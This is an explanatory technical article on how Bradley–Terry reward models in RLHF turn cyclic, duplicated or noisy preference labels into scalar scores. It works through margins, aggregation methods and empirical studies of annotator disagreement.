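# What scalar reward models learn from cyclic and contradictory preference labels

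## How a reward model turns pairwise labels into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can still say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference labels, each recording that a person or another AI system judged one response better than another for a given prompt, and fit a reward model to those labels. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the first language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores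 them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards responses that score higher.

If two annotators disagreed, or if one annotator judged by accuracy in the morning and by tone in the afternoon, that can affect the policy only through the reward model's score.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that item i beats item j with a probability equal to i's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the assumption becomes

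P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probability. Inverting the formula gives the margin for any preference probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds. The margin is 0 for a 50% preference, 1.10 for 75%, 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%.

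To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss. For a single label it is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one and grows steadily as the order reverses. Minimising the average over all labels is the same as finding the scores under which the observed labels are most probable.

Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B for the same prompt. If m is the margin r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −0.75 ln σ(m) − 0.25 ln σ(−m). Its slope is σ(m) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.75, which gives m = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The loss there is about 0.56, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at m = 0. At m = 3 it rises to about 0.80, because the loss on the 25 labels favoring B has grown by more than the loss on the other 75 has shrunk. No score can bring the loss below 0.56, because the annotators disagree. If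 all 100 had preferred A, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, so no finite margin would be best.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has one fixed value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and then picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the differences between biases have the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under these assumptions, the 25 dissenters are people whose bias happened to outweigh a real difference in value, and everyone's bias scatters around the same underlying score. This describes careless or hesitant labelling fairly well, but it is a rather poor description of two groups of people who want different things.

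### Conflicting duplicates and preference cycles

Two kinds of inconsistency can turn up in the labels, and the formula copes with them very differently.

Conflicting duplicates are labels on the same pair of responses that disagree about which is better, as when one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The 100 labels above include many of them. No ranking can satisfy all the labels in a conflicting set, but scores can still match their proportions, as the margin of 1.10 does for a 75–25 split.

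A preference cycle is a set of preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking satisfies all three, because r(A) would have to be greater than r(B), r(B) greater than r(C), and r(C) greater than r(A). The scores also can't match the proportion of annotators who hold each preference. Suppose 75% of annotators hold each of the three. Matching the first two requires a margin of 1.10 between A and B and another 1.10 between B and C. This puts A ahead of C by 2.20, which predicts that 90% of people prefer A to C, but only 25% do in the labels.

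*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) writes this dependence as a formula in which any two of the three probabilities determine the third. The paper also shows how sensitive the third can be to small changes in the other two. In one example, a dataset prefers one response to a second 99% of the time and the second to a third only 2% of the time. Two models learn the first figure as 99.99% and 98.01%, both within two percentage points of the data. By the formula, the model that learned 99.99% gives the first response a 99.5% chance of beating the third, while the other model gives it about 50%. The predictions differ this much because the formula adds log odds, and 99.99% and 98.01% are far apart on that scale (9.2 and 3.9).

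Around any closed loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, the score margins add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. The cycle sum is the total of the log odds observed in the labels around the same loop. One score per response can reproduce all the observed proportions only if every cycle sum is zero, and for the cycle above it is 3.30. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove an equivalent condition that the ratio of wins to losses on every pair must equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to each response.

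A dataset can fail this test without containing a preference cycle. If 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C, the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority. But the cycle sum is 1.10 instead of zero, because scores that fit the first two preferences predict that A beats C 90% of the time.

In reward data, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons and no literal loops. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of rival chatbots, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average, by the count Sun and colleagues cite. A reward model can score responses that were compared only once, and new ones, only because it works from their features and gives similar responses similar scores. Contradictions can therefore arise between kinds of response. For example,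 brief answers may beat thorough ones in some pairs, thorough ones may beat friendly ones in others, and friendly ones may beat brief ones in the rest. In a small worked example, A, B and C can stand for either single responses or kinds of response.

### Where inconsistent labels come from

Some contradictory labels are mistakes, as when an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, the annotator's choice is little better than chance. Labels also depend on the answer options. Anthropic's early annotation scale had eight points and no middle, so annotators who might have called a tie had to pick a side, whereas Chatbot Arena lets people declare a tie. Developers then usually reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected", which gives slight and strong preferences the same label.

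Other inconsistencies would remain even if annotators were perfectly careful. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert goes through the axioms under which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences, and argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences change during and after labelling, and they depend on context and on how the question is framed. On complex material they can be cyclic. They also have many dimensions, among them helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, which the reward model has to combine into one number. An annotator who compares A with B on accuracy, B with C on length and C with A on tone can be right each time and still produce a cycle. The criterion is then hidden context, which affects the label but is never shown to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually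 hidden too.

Pooling can make a cycle out of people who are each entirely consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a cycle. Nobody made a mistake or changed their mind, so more labels from the same people would only confirm the cycle.

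### Training as a weighted compromise

When no scores fit the data exactly, Bradley–Terry training still returns a set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the preference proportions in the data and the model's predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the extra average loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities instead of the right ones. If 75% of annotators prefer A, predicting 75% gives an average loss of 0.56 and predicting 50% gives 0.69, so the divergence for the 50% prediction is 0.13. The divergence is zero only when prediction and data agree, and it rises steeply for confident errors. Predicting 99% for the same pair gives a divergence of 0.60.

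The average loss over all the labels on one pair is the sum of two parts. The first is the loss from predicting the true proportion of labels favoring each response, which depends only on the annotators and not on the scores. The second is the divergence between that proportion and the model's prediction. Training can therefore reduce only the total divergence across pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. If some set of scores fits every pair, the total falls to zero and training with enough data recovers the true preferences. Otherwise, training settles on the lowest total available. If the scores can take any value, only one set reaches this minimum, up to a constant added to all of them, provided that the comparisons link all the responses and no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest.

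The triangle with three 75% preferences and no cycle illustrates the compromise. The table gives the probabilities that the fitted scores predict when annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often, and A with C at a higher or lower rate.

| Comparisons of A with C | A over B | B over C | A over C | r(A) − r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 90% | 2.20 |
| As many as for each other pair | 68% | 68% | 82% | 1.51 |
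| Ten times as many | 64% | 64% | 76% | 1.16 |

With no direct comparisons of A and C, the data contain no loop, and the model fits the two observed pairs perfectly but gets the third wrong. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the error spreads over all three. With ten times as many comparisons of A and C, the model's prediction for that pair comes within about a point of the true value, but its predictions for the other two get worse. The annotators' opinions are the same in every row, so changing only which pairs they are asked to compare nearly halves the margin between A and C.

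Munos and colleagues show that the fitted scores do preserve each response's average win rate against the responses it was compared with. In the middle row, the scores imply that A beats B 68% of the time and C 82%, and the average of 75% matches the labels. They also prove that whenever the best-fitting scores get some pair wrong, some other way of sampling the same responses would have led to different margins. In practice, the sample consists of the responses that developers' models happened to write and the pairs that the developers sent out for labelling.

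More labels do not remove the error that arises when no scores can fit the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 16 items, in which they altered a set of preferences so that no scores could fit it, without changing the closest Bradley–Terry scores. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error of the learned scores, measured against those closest scores, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. With 131,072 labels, the predicted probabilities still missed the true preferences by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points in a control run on preferences that scores could fit. Because the researchers built the misfit themselves, the results confirm that training converges toward the closest scores but don't show how large the gap is for real annotators.

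Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, since any rescaling that keeps the order still identifies the better response. That argument is reasonable for the triangle above, where A scores higher than B and B higher than C in every row. It is much weaker for a cycle, where no right order exists and uneven comparison counts can decide which response scores highest.

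## One pair of responses labelled both ways

The simplest contradiction involves a single pair of responses. Suppose *a* labels put A ahead of B, *b* labels put B ahead of A, and no other labels affect the two scores. The slope calculation for the 75–25 split carries over to any counts. At a margin of m = r(A) − r(B), the slope of the total loss is b σ(m) − a (1 − σ(m)). During training, each label for A pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(m), and each label for B pushes it down with a force of σ(m). The margin stops moving when the two totals are equal, which happens at σ(m) = a / (a + b). Converting that probability to log odds gives

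m = ln(a / b).

With three labels for A and two for B, each label pushes with a force of 0.5 at a margin of zero. The totals are 1.5 upwards and 1.0 downwards, so the margin rises. At ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405 the model predicts 60% for A, so the three labels for A push with 0.4 each and the two for B with 0.6 each. Both totals are then 1.2, and the margin stops rising. Any fitted scores preserve win rates in this way. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states this for sports teams as a balance between expected and actual wins.

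| Labels for A and for B | Share for A | Best margin | Average loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 and 2 | 60% | 0.405 | 0.673 |
| 3 and 1 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 |
| 5 and 0 | 100% | none, since a larger one is always better | approaches 0 |

At a margin of zero, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per label whatever the split, so the last column also shows how much learning the pair reduces the loss. The reduction is 0.020 per label for the 3–2 split and up to 0.693 for the unanimous pair, about 34 times as much. Training can therefore reduce the loss far more on pairs where annotators agree.

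In a Bradley–Terry model, one label each way is evidence that responses A and B are equally good, which is different from having no labels for the pair. Without labels, the margin between A and B could take whatever value the rest of the data implied. If that value were 2, adding one label each way would give an average loss of 1.13 per label, compared with 0.693 at a margin of zero, so training would pull the two scores closer together.

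### When no finite margin exists

In the 5–0 case nothing pushes the margin down. The upward force shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps rising throughout training. If the margin starts at zero and rises at a speed equal to the force from one label, it reaches 2.2 after 10 units of training, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. The same five labels therefore produce a model that predicts 90% for A if training stops at 10 units and 99% if it stops at 100.

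Developers can also add regularisation, a penalty on large values, to the loss. The table below shows what happens to two pairs when the penalty is λm²/2 and developers train until the margin settles.

| Penalty strength λ | Margin for a 3–2 split | Margin for a 5–0 split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 4.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.18 |

Lowering the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the unanimous pair's margin by two thirds, because only the penalty limits that margin. It barely changes the disputed pair's margin, which the two labels for B also limit.

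With more than two responses, finite best-fitting scores exist if and only if the graph of wins is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, and it is strongly connected when a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Ernst Zermelo reached this result in 1929, and the mathematician Lester Ford proved it in 1957. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that strong connectivity is equivalent to the earlier condition that no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest.

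If one group of responses has won every comparison against the rest, no finite scores minimize the loss. Adding 1 to every score in that group leaves the margins within each group unchanged and widens every margin between the groups in the direction of the labels. This lowers the loss, and adding another 1 lowers it further.

The condition can fail even when every team has at least one win and one loss. In one of Butler and Whelan's examples, teams A and B play each other twice and win once each, C and D do the same, and A beats C in the only other game. Neither C nor D has beaten A or B, so the fitted probability that A or B beats C or D is 100%, even for B against D, who never played each other. Adding one game in which D beats B makes the graph strongly connected. Under the balance rule, this moves D from infinitely far below A to the same score as A, with both ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above B and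 C.

Adding the game helped because it closed a loop. If the comparisons link all the responses, the graph of wins is strongly connected exactly when every arrow lies on a directed loop. A loop of two arrows is a pair of conflicting duplicates, and a longer loop is a preference cycle. So if a model can give each response any score, the best-fitting scores are finite only when every label is part of a contradiction. The contradictions determine how large the margins are. In a dataset without any, the size of the margins depends on the optimiser's settings.

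If a reward model could score each response freely, reward data would nearly always fail this test, because a typical pair is labelled once and its responses appear in no other pair, so no finite margin is best. When a model scores responses from shared features, the best margin can be finite even if no pair has conflicting labels. Suppose length is the only feature the model can use, the two responses in each of 100 pairs differ in length by the same amount, and the longer one wins in 70 pairs. The model must give the longer response the same margin in every pair, and the best margin is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. A large neural network that can memorise individual responses can avoid this constraint and increase every margin in the direction of its label, so regularisation and early stopping again determine how large the margins get. Real reward models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

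Small samples often hide disagreement. If 75% of a large population prefers A, five annotators drawn at random will all agree about 24% of the time, and a single annotator's label can't show any disagreement. Bong and Rinaldo prove a general condition under which finite scores very probably exist. The condition is harder to meet when responses differ greatly in strength or when the comparisons link them only loosely. Capping the scores at a fixed size is a common remedy that guarantees a solution, but Bong and Rinaldo object that choosing a suitable cap requires knowing the true range of scores in advance, which is unrealistic in many settings.

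Fitting software still returns numbers when no optimum exists, so the problem is easy to overlook. Butler and Whelan note that when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some of the scores do not exist. Accuracy is also not enough to check the scale of the scores. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs for which it predicts 75%, the labels go that way 75% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the calibration of RLHF reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy. A margin of 1.10 from a trained reward model therefore may not mean that 75% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring response.

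### Keeping all the labels, the majority or one at random

Developers who collect five labels on a pair can train on each label as a separate example, keep one label for the majority winner, or pick one of the five at random. For a 3–2 split, the table shows the result for a single pair and for 100 such pairs that the model cannot tell apart, for example because the only difference it detects in each pair is that the response with three labels is longer.

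| Labels kept | Margin for one pair alone | Shared margin for 100 similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Majority label | grows without limit towards A | grows without limit towards the longer response |
| One at random | grows without limit, towards A with 60% probability and B with 40% | about 0.4, typically between 0.2 and 0.6 |

Keeping one label at random loses the disagreement within a single pair but roughly preserves the proportion across many pairs. In the 100 pairs, it keeps around 60 labels for the longer response, give or take five. Majority voting removes the disagreement from all 100 pairs. It also records a 3–2 pair and a 5–0 pair identically, as one win for the majority side.

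Developers could also train directly on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this, using the squared difference between that fraction and the model's prediction as its loss. For a 60% preference, the best margin is still 0.405, but the loss there is zero instead of 0.673 because the target is now the fraction itself.

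The 100 pairs in the table all split exactly 3–2. With real annotators the splits would vary, and the majority would sometimes choose the other response. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the longer response. The majority of five then chooses it 68% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a margin of 0.77. With 25 annotators per pair, the majority chooses it 85% of the time, and the margin becomes 1.71. Training on all the labels would give a margin of 0.405 in both cases, because the annotators' preferences are the same.

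*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version of this. In its model, several labellers judge each item, and the probability of each answer depends on a weighted sum of the item's features. When that probability follows the logistic curve, fitting all the labels recovers both the relative sizes of the weights and their overall scale. Fitting majority labels recovers the relative sizes but inflates the scale roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labellers. In the example, going from 5 to 25 annotators multiplied the margin by 2.2, close to the square root of 5 (2.24). Majority labels also give a less precise estimate of the relative sizes, because voting discards most of the information in the extra labels. Cheng, Asi and Duchi add that on easy problems, voting is likely to remove all contradiction from the dataset, so the fit becomes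 unstable and may have no best solution.

Cheng and colleagues also make a case for majority voting. If the labellers' errors do not follow the logistic curve, a model that fits all the labels stops becoming more precise as the number of labellers per item grows, while a model that fits majority labels continues to improve. A developer who only needs to know which response is better, and distrusts the Bradley–Terry formula, could reasonably use majority labels. In the experiments, on two real datasets and a large partly synthetic one, the models that learned from majority labels were poorly calibrated and classified less accurately. The theory also assumes that all labellers apply the same weights to the features and differ only in how noisily they do so, so it does not justify voting when the minority has different preferences.

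A reward model trained on all the labels can learn the right margin, but it does not always do so. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as standard practice, and reports that reward models gave disputed pairs margins similar to those of high-agreement pairs even when trained on every annotator's label.

### What the margin leaves out

A reward model that fits a 3–2 split perfectly gives a margin of 0.405, and it would give the same margin for a split of 3,000 to 2,000. The approximate standard error of ln(a/b) is the square root of 1/a + 1/b, which is 0.91 for five labels and 0.03 for 5,000. Five labels are therefore compatible with a strong preference either way, and five annotators tossing coins would produce a 3–2 split in one direction or the other 62.5% of the time. With 5,000 labels, there is practically no doubt that a modest majority prefers A. A pair with more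 labels has more influence during training on scores that it shares with other pairs, but the number of labels can't be recovered from the final margin.

The fitted margin can also be the same for a near-tie and a dispute. A 50–50 split can come from annotators who all find the responses about equally good and choose almost at random, or from two equal camps, one choosing A 99% of the time and the other B 99% of the time. Fitted separately, the camps would have margins of +4.60 and −4.60, but fitted together they have a margin of zero, as the indifferent annotators do. Asking each annotator to judge the same pair twice on separate occasions would reveal the difference, because indifferent people would repeat their first answer about half the time and members of the camps about 98% of the time. A dataset with one anonymous label per person can't separate the two cases.

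There is a further ambiguity even when everyone wants the same thing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two equally good summaries are close. A sound proof and a fluent proof with an error on the ninth line differ a great deal in value, but annotators in a hurry may still choose between them almost evenly. A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a small margin. Xing represents the observed log odds as

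log odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that annotators would find if they considered everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier β measures how much attention they give to that difference. The default η covers whatever influences the choice regardless of quality, such as the order of the responses or a familiar format. Xing motivates the formula with an economic theory in which people ration their attention because it takes effort, but he adopts the formula as a simplification and does not fully derive it.

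Many combinations of these quantities give a margin of 0.405. Each row of the table predicts the same 60–40 split for every future sample of labels.

| True difference Δ | Attention β | Default η | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 | A is slightly better |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 | A is much better, but few annotators notice |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.905 | B is better, but A has the more appealing format |

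Xing proves that, for any set of comparison probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, any choice of rewards and attention levels can reproduce the data exactly with suitable defaults. Even if every default is zero, any rewards whose order agrees with the majority on each pair will fit, given suitable attention levels. So collecting more labels of the same kind, using a larger reward model or adding a Bayesian prior (an assumption about which rewards are likely) cannot recover the true rewards on its own. Recovering them requires an outside restriction that separates reward from attention and defaults. If attention is the same for every pair and the defaults are zero, the problem is mild because attention only rescales the scores. If attention varies between pairs, the fitted scores can rank the responses wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair.

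Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when its level is known. Suppose the defaults are zero and the better response has an advantage of 1, so that attentive annotators would prefer it 73% of the time. By Xing's lower bound, any method needs at least four labels to find the better response with an error rate of at most 5%. If attention falls to a tenth of that level, annotators prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time and the minimum rises to 325 labels, while with no attention, no number of labels is enough.

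To show what labels leave out, Xing reanalysed a perception experiment by Tavares and colleagues. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference between the bars is known for every trial, whereas for written responses it would be a matter of judgement. A participant's choice carried 0.33 bits of information, of a possible one bit, about which bar was closer. It carried only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, because large and small differences favoured each bar equally often. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

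Repeating a comparison would give more information about the size of the difference, since people choose the better option more often as the difference grows, but it would identify only the product of difference and attention. Among the participants, the effect of one step of true difference on the log odds ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive to 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a difference of one step, the least sensitive participant would choose the better bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. A reward model fitted separately to each person's choices would therefore give the same pair of bars a margin six times as large for one as for the other. For the same true difference, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of difference. This does not show that looking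 caused the choice, because people may look longer at what they are already inclined to choose.

Xing recommends that annotation platforms release response times, which they typically record already. The experiment supports this only in part. It tested judgments of angles, not preferences between texts, and the smaller differences were also harder to see. It had no equivalent of the fluent proof with a hidden error, where the difference is large but annotators may miss it quickly and confidently. Response times might then make the pair look easy. Even in the favorable setting of the bars, response time gave only about a tenth as much information about the size of the difference as the choice gave about its direction.

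## Real disagreement between annotators and randomly flipped labels

*Diverging Preferences* examined how often annotators disagree and why, using the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

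A pair counts as disputed here if annotators preferred different responses, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw fewer disputes than the annotators had produced.

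### What the disputes were about

The researchers read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. The table gives the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
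| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduces itself as a server, and in the other it prints a command prompt and waits.

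The researchers conclude that individual preference explains most disputes, since matters such as length, technical level and ambiguity influenced over 75% of them. Sorting the disputes also took judgement, and when three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was only about 0.6. The errors in the last row are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. They are more like the proof with a hidden error than an accidental click.

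### The margins that reward models gave to disputed pairs

For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned Bradley–Terry reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. On new pairs, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%.

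| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Disputed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Disputed, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

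On MultiPref, the models were as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. For the models trained on all labels, the average probabilities correspond to margins of 0.68 and 0.70. The models were most confident about the pairs that split annotators most sharply. However, they gave smaller margins to ties, so they could detect responses of similar quality. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on all labels was four points less confident about disputed pairs, a small difference in the right direction. The samples are also small, with 74 sharply disputed pairs in MultiPref and 69 in HelpSteer2.

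Training on all the labels lowered confidence everywhere, not just where annotators disagreed. On the MultiPref test set the average probability fell from 76.2% to 64.7%, which corresponds to a drop in margin from 1.16 to 0.61. The margin shrank by a factor of about 1.9, close to the factor of two by which majority labels from four annotators should inflate the scale under the square-root rule of Cheng and colleagues. On HelpSteer2 the factor was only about 1.2.

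Under the ln(a/b) rule, a model trained on all labels should learn a smaller margin for a disputed pair, but only if it can tell disputed pairs from unanimous ones. Suppose annotators unanimously prefer the longer answer in half of the pairs that differ in length and split evenly on the other half. If the model cannot tell from the text which half a pair belongs to, it gives every such pair the same margin, ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, which is too small for the unanimous pairs and too large for the disputed ones. The MultiPref results are what one would expect if features such as length drive both the agreement and the disputes.

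Labels from AI judges would hide disagreement between annotators. A language model asked to compare the responses named a winner for 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs annotators agreed on. In disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the model chose the compliant response 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4% of the time. A developer who trains on such labels gets one side of the dispute and no sign that annotators disagreed.

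### Detecting disputed pairs

The researchers also tried to build reward models that predict disagreement. Their main proposal gives each response a mean reward and a variance. The difference between two responses' rewards then has a normal distribution, and the model treats each annotator's opinion as a draw from it. A draw within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 away from zero as a slight preference, and one farther away as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each kind of label matches the annotators' labels.

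If two responses have equal mean rewards, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the reward difference predicts 68% ties, 32% slight preferences and almost no significant ones. A standard deviation of 2 predicts 20% ties, 35% slight preferences and 45% significant ones, with the significant ones split evenly between the two responses. A Bradley–Terry model would assign a margin of zero in both cases, whereas the variance distinguishes indifferent annotators from those with strong opposing preferences.

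The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a Bradley–Terry model, a smaller margin counts as a higher disagreement score.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
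| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 scores | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry margins did slightly worse than guessing at identifying disputed pairs. The best alternative raised AUROC by about 0.16 without a large loss of accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.648 is still weak. A developer who used this method to set disputed pairs aside would miss many of them and remove many undisputed ones. The method also needs several graded labels per pair for training, which most datasets lack.

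Work since 2024 has changed what reward models learn from more than it has improved the detection of disputes. Training on vote shares, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also needs several labels per pair. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the strength of each preference instead. Its training data, also from HelpSteer2, rates each pair on seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In this method, known as ordinal regression, the model learns a score for each response and a set of cut-off points that divide the range of possible margins into seven intervals. The loss is low when a pair's margin falls in the interval that matches its label.

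On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with modified Bradley–Terry losses, with cut-offs fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Strength of preference is therefore partly predictable, and training only on "chosen" and "rejected" labels discards some of that information. But one person's strong preference is a poor predictor of whether another person shares it, so graded labels do not replace several annotators.

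Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their ordinal model's mistakes were less severe. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer, a standard Bradley–Terry model misordered 433 pairs by an average margin of 3.83, while the ordinal model misordered 282 by an average of 0.50. The drop in the size of the errors is harder to interpret than the drop in their number, because a margin of 0.50 may mean quite different things in the two models. The ordinal training includes a penalty that keeps the cut-offs small, and nothing comparable limits the Bradley–Terry margins.

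### What random flips do to a preference

The experiments on noisy labels mostly start from a different assumption, that each label has a correct value which some accident has altered. In the simplest version, every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the responses contain. A preference probability p then becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping each label with probability ε moves every preference probability towards 50% by the same proportion. As long as ε is below one half, a response that the majority preferred before the flips is still preferred by the majority afterwards. At ε = 0.2, the distance from 50% shrinks by 40%.

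| Preference before flips | After 20% flips | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | no limit | 1.39 |

Random flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. The margin falls by 44% for a 75% preference and by 71% for a 99% preference. No margin can exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39, because at least a fifth of the labels for each pair now favor the less preferred response.

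Random flips shrink the margins unevenly, so they can make preferences that scores fitted perfectly impossible to fit exactly. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C. The log odds are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, so the cycle sum is zero. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the log odds become 0.62, 0.62 and 1.05, and the cycle sum becomes 0.19. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict 63.6%, 63.6% and 75.4%, while the proportions after flipping are 65%, 65% and 74%. The errors are at most 1.4 points and the ranking is unchanged, so the misfit would rarely matter.

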